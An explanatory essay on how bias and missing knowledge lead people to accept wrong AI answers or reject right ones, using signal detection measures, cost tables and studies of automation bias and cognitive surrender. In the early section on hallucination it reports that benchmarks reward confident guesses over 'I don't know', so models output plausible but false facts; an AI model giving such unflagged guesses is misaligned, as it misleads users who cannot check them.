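# How human bias and missing knowledge distort the evaluation of AI outputs

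## Two ways to misjudge an AI answer

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that generate text in reply to a request. People use them to look up facts, draft letters, write software and summarise documents, and in most of these uses somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough to act on. A reviewer is anyone who makes that decision, from a casual user to an employee whose whole job is checking. Reviewers sometimes accept outputs that are wrong and reject outputs that are right. Some of these mistakes come from bias, when a reviewer trusts or distrusts an output more than it warrants. Others come from missing knowledge, because a person who does not know a subject often cannot see that an answer about it is false.

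Many people now ask a language model what they once typed into a search engine. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) lists reliance on false answers as an obvious problem for these users. These errors may be hard to notice. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only "if you know". Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Someone who asked only once would have seen one ordinary-looking date and might not have suspected an error.

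Professionals face the same difficulty with more at stake. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lawyers who cited six nonexistent cases in a brief filed in a New York federal court. The lawyers did not know that a language model had made the cases up.

Such errors read well because of how developers train and test the models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model trained to predict the next word learns regular patterns such as grammar and spelling, but remains prone to error on facts that appear only once in the training text, such as a private person's birthday. Most of the popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that outputs a plausible guess scores higher than one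 that abstains.

Accepting a wrong output is a false acceptance, and rejecting a correct or useful one is a false rejection. Research papers mostly call these errors overreliance and underreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour and need not match how the person feels. A programmer who distrusts an AI tool but ships its insecure code anyway because time is short has still made a false acceptance. A reviewer can also withhold judgement until they know more, as the lawyers could have done by looking up the cases first. Withholding judgement avoids both errors for the moment, but it takes time and effort.

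### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A reviewer who can't tell good answers from bad can accept as many bad answers as one who can tell them apart fairly well but accepts most answers anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, measures these two failings separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair outputs.

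The theory places outputs on a single scale of how convincing they seem to the reviewer. Correct and wrong outputs both vary along this scale, so each group forms a bell-shaped curve. The curve for correct outputs is normally centered higher on the scale, but the two curves overlap. Discrimination is the distance between their peaks. The acceptance threshold is the point on the scale above which the reviewer accepts an output. Lowering the threshold lets in more correct outputs but also more wrong ones. Only greater discrimination can reduce both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances at once.

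Let H be the share of correct outputs that a reviewer accepts, and F the share of wrong outputs that the same reviewer accepts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the standard formulas for discrimination (d′) and the threshold (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones. The reviewer leans towards accepting outputs if c is negative and towards rejecting them if c is positive. Both formulas assume for convenience that the two curves are normal and equally wide, which won't be exactly true for any real reviewer.

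A reviewer who accepts 95% of correct outputs and 80% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about −1.24, since z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.80) is 0.84. The low d′ means the reviewer is weak at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, and the strongly negative c means they are very ready to accept.

Papers differ over what counts as the signal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which designs tests of how well people work with AI, counts a caught error as the hit. This reverses the sign of c without changing the substance. The paper describes overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

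### How ignorance and trust enter the formulas

A knowledge gap, meaning something the reviewer does not know and would need to know to see that an output is right or wrong, mainly lowers d′. To a reader who has never practised law, a real citation and an invented one look alike: two names, a volume number, a year. The curves lie almost on top of each other, and no choice of threshold will separate them. Suppose the reviewer from the last example learned enough to accept only 20% of wrong outputs while still accepting 95% of correct ones. Then d′ would rise from 0.8 to about 2.5. (The value of c would change as well, to about −0.4, because the formula measures c from the midpoint between the curves, and the midpoint shifts when one curve does.)

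A general readiness to trust or distrust mainly moves the threshold. If the same reviewer became warier without learning anything, until c reached zero, the formulas imply that he or she would accept 66% of correct outputs and 34% of wrong ones. False acceptances would fall by more than half, but false rejections would rise from 5% of correct outputs to 34%. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny and to neglect evidence against it, lowers the threshold. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to give advice less weight because a machine produced it, raises the threshold.

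*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which a change of threshold could easily be mistaken for a gain in discrimination. Participants received advice from an AI system that combines several kinds of input, with or without a written explanation. The explanations raised the share of cases that people handled appropriately by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it was split up by input. They did this by making people follow the advice more, and the increase was not measurably different for correct and incorrect advice. In one comparison, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. This suggests that the explanations lowered the threshold for accepting advice and left discrimination roughly unchanged, though the test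 cannot rule out a small difference.

Some biases change both the threshold and discrimination because they act before the reviewer weighs anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues, in which a person must find the signs of a problem before judging them. Poor attention, low motivation, too little training or a badly designed screen can all hinder that search. A reviewer who expects the machine to be right demands less of an answer, which lowers the threshold. The same reviewer may also stop looking sooner and miss an inconsistent date or a nonexistent source, which lowers discrimination. Telling such a person to be more sceptical will correct the threshold but won't improve the search unless it also makes them look more carefully.

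### One hundred answers

Reviewing AI outputs can lead to more wrong decisions than accepting them all unread. If the reviewer with d′ of 0.8 checks 100 outputs, 80 of them correct, rejecting 5% of the correct outputs makes 4 false rejections, and accepting 80% of the incorrect ones makes 16 false acceptances. That leaves 80 right decisions, the same as accepting everything. If the model improves so that 95 of the 100 outputs are correct, the same reviewer, with unchanged error rates, makes an average of 4.75 false rejections and 4 false acceptances. That leaves 91.25 right decisions, compared with 95 for accepting everything.

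Counting decisions treats the two errors as equally bad, but often they are not. A false rejection may lead to half an hour of rewriting, while a false acceptance may lead to a court sanction. The last column of the table gives each false rejection a weight of one and each false acceptance a weight of five. The table also includes the better-informed reviewer, who accepts 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones.

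| Correct outputs | Policy | False rejections | False acceptances | Right decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | Accept everything | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 80 of 100 | Reject everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 80 of 100 | Reviewer, d′ 0.8 | 4 | 16 | 80 | 84 |
| 80 of 100 | Reviewer, d′ 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 92 | 24 |
| 95 of 100 | Accept everything | 0 | 5 | 95 | 25 |
| 95 of 100 | Reject everything | 95 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
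| 95 of 100 | Reviewer, d′ 0.8 | 4.75 | 4 | 91.25 | 24.75 |
| 95 of 100 | Reviewer, d′ 2.5 | 4.75 | 1 | 94.25 | 9.75 |

With 80 correct outputs and unequal penalties, the weaker reviewer now does better than accepting everything, with a total penalty of 84 instead of 100. But not using the model at all would have brought a penalty of only 80. With 95 correct, the weaker reviewer's penalty is 24.75, barely below the 25 for accepting everything. Even the better-informed reviewer, who catches four errors in five, makes slightly fewer right decisions than a person who accepts everything from this more accurate model. That reviewer is worth using only because the errors caught carry large penalties.

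So the value of review depends on how accurate the model is, how well the reviewer discriminates, and what each error costs. The threshold matters too, and for given values of the other quantities there is a best one. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard result, which in the present terms runs as follows. If p is the proportion of outputs that are correct, the reviewer should accept an output when the evidence favours "correct" over "wrong" by a factor greater than

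β\* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection]

With p at 0.8 and costs of five to one, β\* is 1.25. For a reviewer whose d′ is 0.8, that corresponds to a c of about +0.28, a slight reluctance to accept answers, whereas the reviewer in the example accepted them very readily. Moving the threshold there would produce about 36 false rejections and 5 false acceptances, and would cut the total cost from 84 to about 61, well under the cost of refusing the model. With equal costs, the best possible threshold gives about 80.5 right decisions out of 100, half a decision more than no review, so only better discrimination will help that reviewer much.

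The right threshold for accepting an AI's answer also depends on how accurate the reviewer would be unaided. Berger and colleagues work this out for people who reach their own answer before seeing the AI's. A neutral threshold is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. It is better to accept the AI's answer more readily if the AI is more accurate, and less readily if the person is. In one dataset they reanalysed, people trying to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time, while the AI, a simple statistical text classifier, was right 87% of the time. Those people would have done better by taking its advice more often, even if they were no better at telling when it was wrong.

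These results are of little use to a reviewer who does not know p, and few reviewers know it for the task in front of them. Also, d′ may fall as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the errors of more capable systems become harder to detect because the outputs look more convincing. They do not measure this effect, but if they are right, the weaker reviewer's figures for the 95-correct model are too optimistic.

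### The cost of checking

The table leaves out the reviewer's time. *Alignment Debt* (2025) treats verification as work for the user, who may cross-check a claim against trusted sources, consult a second model, or ask someone local who knows. It measures this work by whether people report verifying outputs and how many sources they consult when they do. It also notes that most research has looked at fields such as medicine and law, where mistakes are clearly harmful, and has paid less attention to how routine checks add up in ordinary use.

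Some of the gains from review disappear once we count the reviewer's time. When 80 of 100 outputs were correct, the weaker reviewer saved 16 units compared with accepting everything, or 0.16 of a unit per output. If the time needed to read each output carefully is worth more than that, review saves nothing overall. For the model with 95 correct outputs, the margin is 0.0025 of a unit per output.

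A person who skips a check is not always being careless. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on measuring reliance, reports that people are less likely to accept wrong advice when a right answer matters more to them. For example, they are less likely to accept it when trying to avoid sending an unprofessional email to a boss than when judging the sentiment of a tweet. Ibrahim and colleagues add that attention is limited, so when a task demands more than a person can process, they may accept the model's output as it stands.

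Kalai and colleagues give a rule for when a model should answer instead of abstaining, and a reviewer can use the same rule to decide whether to accept an answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points and abstaining scores zero, then answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). When L is 5, that threshold is about 83%. A reviewer who can't check an answer, and for whom accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, should accept it if they are at least that confident it is right and reject it otherwise.

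Now suppose the reviewer can settle the question with a check that carries a loss of k units. Accepting an output that is correct with probability p has an expected loss of 5(1 − p), and rejecting it has an expected loss of p. Checking is the best choice when k is smaller than both. At k = 0.5, this holds between 50% and 90% confidence. Reviewers above that range should accept the output, those below it should reject it, and those within it should check. If k exceeds about 0.83, checking is never worthwhile with these losses.

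The weak point of the calculation is p, which the reviewer has to estimate, and missing knowledge can make that estimate wrong. Someone who is 95% sure that an invented citation is real will conclude, by sound reasoning, that the output isn't worth checking.

### How studies measure reliance

To find d′ and c for real people, a researcher needs to know which outputs were correct and what each person did with them. Much of the literature records less than that. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments, chosen because they all tried to measure appropriate reliance. Even in this group, eight reported the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the AI's, and eight reported the switch fraction, which is the share in which the person changes an initial answer after seeing the advice. The weight of advice, a related measure, is how far a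 person moves a numerical estimate towards the AI's. All three measure how much people follow the AI, regardless of whether it was right.

Agreement is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose 80 of 100 outputs are correct and two reviewers each accept 80. One accepts exactly the correct ones. The other accepts 64 correct outputs and 16 wrong ones, the average result of picking 80 at random, and so rejects 16 correct ones. Both agree with the AI 80% of the time, but the first makes no errors and the second makes 32. A high agreement rate may mean only that the AI is usually right and the reviewer can tell.

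Splitting the results by whether the AI was correct gives the rates of overreliance and underreliance, which removes most of the problem. However, a person who agrees with wrong advice still counts as overreliant, even if they would have given the same wrong answer alone. For that reason, 20 of the 22 studies had people answer first, see the advice, and then answer again.

The two-step design records three things about each decision: whether the first answer was right, whether the advice was right and whether the final answer was right. That gives eight possible cases, and in four of them the person and the AI disagreed at the start. Two widely used measures cover only those four. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the correct answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps the correct answer when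 their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. A person who always defers scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and a person who never listens gets the opposite scores, so doing well on both requires telling correct advice from wrong advice.

Berger and colleagues provide such figures from ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions. The AI systems were mostly classifiers for images, text or criminal records; the only language model was ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When they did, and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so these people were poor at telling right AI answers from wrong ones and were, if anything, too reluctant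 to accept the AI's answer. This fits poorly with the common view that users believe whatever a machine tells them. One reason may be that the comparison leaves out every case in which a person and the AI made the same mistake. Another may be that many of these people had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, which chatbot users rarely do.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method, which measures the loss from each failing. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI when the person and the AI disagree, and compares three payoffs. R is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who chooses correctly, case by case, whether to follow the person's first answer or the AI's. R<sub>m</sub> is the ideal decision-maker's payoff if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. B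 is the participants' own payoff. The gap R − R<sub>m</sub> is the loss from following the AI too much or too little overall, and R<sub>m</sub> − B is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. Experiments can be compared by dividing both losses by the most that combining the person and the AI could add over the better of the two alone.

They applied this to an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's advice had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. The participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. Correcting the overreliance, for example by warning them to trust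 the AI less, would therefore have gained them very little. The main analysis tends to overstate the loss from poor discrimination, because its ideal benchmark treats the observed data as if they were the whole truth, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more conservative estimate.

These methods suit tasks with one right answer and one moment of decision. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that they fit language models less well. During a conversation, the user's view of the question may shift without any single piece of advice to accept or reject. A long reply can have accurate facts but faulty logic, and a reader may use one paragraph and discard the next. Where researchers can isolate the errors, they can still count decisions claim by claim. For open-ended work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output a person adopts and whether the person achieved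 their goal. For advice on a career or a relationship, there may be no agreed answer to score against, and then neither error has a clear definition. Another limitation is that the participants were novices, often recruited online, in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. About half of the studies acknowledged that participants were lay people working on tasks outside their expertise or interests.

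## Deferring to the machine

People who work with a reliable machine often stop checking it. Psychologists first studied this habit in aviation, after computers took over tasks such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly test scenarios. They used the term automation bias for the errors people make when they rely on a machine's cues instead of looking for information themselves. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it.

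People make both errors with language models. A lawyer who files a citation the model invented makes a commission error. A manager who reads an AI summary of a contract and misses a penalty clause that the summary left out makes an omission error.

### Trust, delegation and surrender

Following a machine is not a bias in itself. A reviewer is justified in trusting a machine if they have good reason to think it reliable on the kind of question at hand, and would trust it less if the evidence changed. People can also hand over a task while still taking responsibility for the answer, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to add up a list of expenses, consider whether the total looks plausible, and then sign the claim.

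Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. In offloading, people keep reasoning and use the AI's output as material. In surrender, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the output replaces the person's judgement instead of supporting it. Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias, which they treat as a name for particular errors. Surrender is a broader dependence that can also lead to a right answer, as when a student copies out a correct proof without reading it.

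An observer can't easily tell whether someone thought hard about an AI's answer, since they may paste it in either way. Users sometimes notice when they haven't thought about it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants described staying busy in a conversation with an AI without reasoning about its content. They skimmed summaries and approved commands without examining them. One liked the speed but felt their coding skills "getting rusty".

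### An assistant that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5 cents.

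Participants with AI access had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each question and could choose whether to use it. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. It hardly matters here that GPT-4o is long out of date, because the researchers controlled when it gave a wrong answer.

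In the first study, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory. Those without AI answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with AI access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to receive more wrong advice were not measurably less confident.

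The second study tested time pressure by giving about half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per question. The third tested incentives with 450 participants. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. Everyone in these two studies also answered one question without AI. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot after consulting it. The last two columns give discrimination (d′) and the acceptance threshold (c), calculated from those averages.

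| Group | Correct without AI | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Study 3, no incentives | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

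Time pressure made people less accurate, with or without AI, but did not measurably make them more deferential. Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis reports more surrender relative to offloading under time pressure. However, it counts people who rejected wrong advice as offloading only if they also found the right answer, and people with 30 seconds were less likely to find it.

Pay and feedback had a larger effect. People rejected wrong advice 42% of the time instead of 20%, and followed correct advice slightly more often. Discrimination rose from about 0.3 to 1.2 while the threshold moved little, which suggests that people worked through the puzzles more carefully. Because the same participants received both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy in this group. Participants were right 45.5% of the time when the chatbot was set to be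 wrong, compared with 64.2% on the question they answered without it.

The 80% figure should be read with care, because many people who followed wrong advice would have been wrong anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of themselves, and more than half of the unaided answers in Study 1 were incorrect. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that the chatbot made no difference on questions where people did not consult it. The 14-point loss then came entirely from the 53% of questions where they did, or about 27 extra errors per 100 consultations. So the advice caused roughly a third of the 80 errors per 100 consultations that people made by following it. In the other two-thirds, people failed to catch a mistake they would probably have made alone.

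The measure of surrender has the same problem. Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of cases, rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 7.1%. Shaw and Nave count all the cases in the first group as surrender. That would include anyone who worked on the puzzle, reached the tempting wrong answer and then found that the chatbot agreed, even though that person had not surrendered their judgment to it.

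In Study 2, about a third of participants used the chatbot once or never, and they scored about the same as people without AI. Across the studies, scores depended most on whether the chatbot was right among people who said they trusted AI. They depended less on it among people who enjoy effortful thinking and among people who did well on a two-minute reasoning test. Trust was the most consistent predictor, and in Study 2 it was the only one of the three that predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice once they had asked for it. These are all correlations. A simple explanation for the one with reasoning ability is that people who can solve the puzzle have their own answer to compare with the chatbot's.

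### The loss of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers as right or wrong, so they could not measure whether AI changes people's willingness to withhold judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Details like these rarely appear in online text, and the model in the experiments, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

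In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer on 36% of questions, while people who could consult the model withheld one on 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with its stored answers, and the rate fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. This was the largest drop in the five experiments, but the others were also large. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen automatically, and withholding fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

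People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right. In the three experiments that scored correctness, the share of correct answers without money at stake fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. So the advice did more than fill gaps, since it also replaced answers that people would otherwise have got right. In one of these experiments, wrong answers rose from about 41% of all responses to 88%. (The advice was not quite always wrong. One of the eighteen stored answers was that the turtle is green, which the researchers accepted as correct.)

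Only one experiment measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when people could win or lose money. Marcoccia and colleagues write in their abstract that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits only the results with money at stake. With no money at stake, confidence was about two and a half times as high with AI as without it.

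People offered the incentive gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding an answer. The incentive made people ask for advice somewhat less, for example on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. It also raised correct answers among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. In the two experiments that reminded people of the payment before every question, it raised their rate of withholding by about 6 percentage points. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on withholding but found no sign of this. The effect of money was modest, while AI had a large effect whether or not people were offered the incentive.

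Deferring cost people money under those payment rules. The averages from the third study imply that people without AI lost about 3 cents over the six questions, while people with AI lost about 36 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to respond. They add that their data can't separate this from two other explanations, that people trusted the AI or that having an answer at hand made it feel easier to commit to one.

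### What rigged questions can show

Marcoccia and colleagues used bad advice because, when an adviser is usually right, following it is mostly sensible, and a researcher can't tell careless agreement from justified trust. If the advice is wrong, its quality can't explain why people follow it. Random assignment then shows that the advice itself changed people's answers.

The participants, however, did not know that the researchers had chosen questions that the chatbot answered wrongly. Someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia can reasonably accept an answer about a film. Accepting such answers shows a bias only if people expect too much of chatbots in general, which neither set of experiments tested. In the conditions without money at stake, a wrong answer was also no worse for participants than a blank.

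Rigged questions also can't show how often people accept errors in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, and the film advice was wrong nearly all the time. If people follow 80% of wrong answers, they accept 40 errors per 100 consultations with an assistant that is wrong half the time, but only 4 with one that is wrong 5% of the time. Newer models also do better on the film questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. No one has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. If they do, that might not be harmful.

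### An adviser that is right 95% of the time

If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a user who accepts everything it produces will accept some wrong outputs, but that user probably isn't biased.

The case for deference is that checking takes time and effort. With the earlier penalties of five to one, checking such an answer is a waste if that time and effort are worth more than 0.25 of a unit. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of how operators watch machines that make a similar assumption. In them, people attend to a source of information according to its expected value and the effort of getting at it, which some theorists call adaptive. The users in *Looks Fine to Me* behaved roughly this way, checking more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry, had little interest in the task or felt confident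 in the AI. Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the machine is the better judge.

When Shaw and Nave added pay and feedback, people rejected more than twice as much of the AI's bad advice. So people were able to check the advice, but hadn't bothered to without the incentives.

This reply rules out the idea that people could not spot the errors, but it does little to show that deferring was unreasonable. A person who weighs effort against reward will also check more when a right answer is worth more, so a defender of deference would predict the same result. The feedback also let people learn that the chatbot was often wrong, and anyone would check such an adviser more closely. For a participant with nothing to gain from a correct answer, accepting the chatbot's answer may have been a reasonable way to save effort.

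The confidence ratings are harder to defend, because a person who skips a check to save time should still know that the answer is unchecked. In Study 1, access to the chatbot raised confidence by about 12 points but accuracy by only about 5, averaged over right and wrong advice. In Study 3, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

Further evidence comes from an older experiment with an aid much more reliable than either of these chatbots. For *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flight task. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for events that needed a response. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Participants knew that the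 aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Overall, the aid helped people respond correctly to more events, an average of 88.7 out of 100, compared with 83.7 for people without it. People with the aid got about 11 more right on the 88 events that it handled properly, but about 6 fewer on the other 12. The aid failed to announce six of those 12, and people with it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while people without it missed only 0.18. On the other six, the aid gave wrong instructions, and people followed an average of 3.92 of them even though their instruments showed otherwise.

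These people did not track the target measurably better than the others or find the task easier, so there is little sign that they saved attention for the joystick. They also underrated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions. Relying on the aid was beneficial overall, but they still showed a bias, because they neglected a check that took a glance while believing that the aid was wrong nearly a fifth of the time.

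Accepting every answer from an adviser that is right 95% of the time can be a good policy. It becomes a bias when people ignore readily available evidence against a particular answer or become more confident than the adviser's record warrants. The record can also mislead, because an average of 95% may combine near-perfect answers on common topics with poor ones on obscure facts. The average therefore doesn't justify a user's trust in a court citation from the model.

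People also have less reason to defer to an aid as it becomes less reliable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time may leave people worse off than no aid. Both rigged assistants were well below that range, so those experiments are better evidence of what happens when an assistant fails on a topic than of how people should treat a good one.

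### Why rare errors are harder to catch

If people check less as a machine improves, they may miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Research on visual search suggests this could happen even when people are trying to find the errors. Searchers are more likely to overlook a target that seldom appears, such as a weapon in airport luggage, and a very accurate model's errors are similarly rare.

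Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested this with a simulated image-recognition system, not a language model. Participants looked for a perfect T among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. The system drew a blue box around the shape it had supposedly identified as a T. In one experiment with 208 people, the system's accuracy varied by group, from 50% to 95% of images.

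People's overall accuracy rose with the accuracy of the system, but their ability to catch one kind of error fell. In these errors, the image contained no T and the box surrounded the wrong shape, so people only had to look inside the box to catch the mistake. Those with the 50% system almost always caught it, while those with the 95% system did so significantly less often. This evidence is limited because each person in the 95% group saw only two such images. A follow-up with systems that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time found a trend in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

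Part of this decline is reasonable, since reviewers should need less evidence to accept an output as a model improves. But that reasoning applies to errors that are hard to tell from correct outputs, and these errors were easy to see. Matzen and colleagues think people had become complacent and stopped looking inside the box.

When the system failed to mark a T, people found it less than 70% of the time at every level of accuracy. A separate group with no boxes found about 74% of the Ts. The missing box seems to have discouraged people from searching, which is the kind of omission error Skitka found with the silent aid.

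A lower rate of catching errors does not necessarily mean more harm, because the model may also make fewer errors. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of the errors of a model that is wrong half the time, and 60% of the errors of a model that is wrong 5% of the time. They let through 5 errors per 100 outputs from the first model and 3 from the second. The danger is assuming that a reviewer who caught most of the worse model's errors will also catch the few that the better model makes.

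Telling people to stay alert may not solve this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that predates today's chatbots, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Shaw and Nave's third study had more encouraging results, but its participants learned after every question whether they had been right. Few chatbot users get such feedback, least of all about the errors they miss.

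### Evidence from a hospital trial

If doctors deferred to AI at work as strongly as participants do in these experiments, reading an AI's suggested diagnosis before seeing a patient should influence the notes they write. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this influence in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before their consultation, two-thirds of the patients spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot built on a small OpenAI model (listed in the paper as GPT-4.0 mini). It asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialists read each report for about 15 seconds. Their consultations with these patients were 28.7% shorter than those with patients who had not used the chatbot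 (3.1 minutes versus 4.4).

The researchers then trained a text classifier to distinguish doctors' notes from consultations with a chatbot report from notes from consultations without one, but it did no better than chance. The two sets of notes also did not differ measurably in how many diagnoses, tests and treatments they listed. Independent experts rated the chatbot's reports well above the doctors' own notes, averaging 4.5 out of 5 against 2.5 for diagnosis, which would be surprising if the doctors had been copying the reports. But the doctors did not ignore them. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of the most valuable features.

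This is real counter-evidence because it comes from professionals who examined their own patients and were responsible for the result. But the researchers had the doctors read each report on the patient's phone to prevent them from copying it directly into the notes. A hospital that put the same text into the record system, next to a button for inserting it, might get different results. The comparison also covered only 876 sets of notes, many with blank sections.

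More importantly, the classifier looked for a general difference between two sets of notes, so a doctor who accepted one wrong diagnosis in fifty would have barely affected its result. When doctors recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's more than nine times in ten. They may have reached the same conclusion independently or followed the report. We can't tell which, because the reports contained no planted errors, unlike those in some other trials with physicians. The trial shows that a chatbot can save doctors time without visibly changing what they write, but not how often they would catch a wrong suggestion.

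## Judging an answer by its fluency, length and tone

The specialists in the hospital trial could compare the chatbot's report with the patient in front of them. Most people who ask a chatbot a question have nothing similar to check the answer against. Someone who asks whether a lease is enforceable, for example, usually doesn't know enough to test the answer. They can still notice surface cues, which are features a reader can judge without knowing the subject, such as how well the answer is written, how long it is, and how confident and friendly it sounds.

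People readily treat fluency, length and tone as evidence that an answer is reliable. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites earlier research in which several participants thought a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), which proposes a framework for studying the false statements that models invent, suggests that the authoritative style of these statements may lead people to trust them or think about them only superficially.

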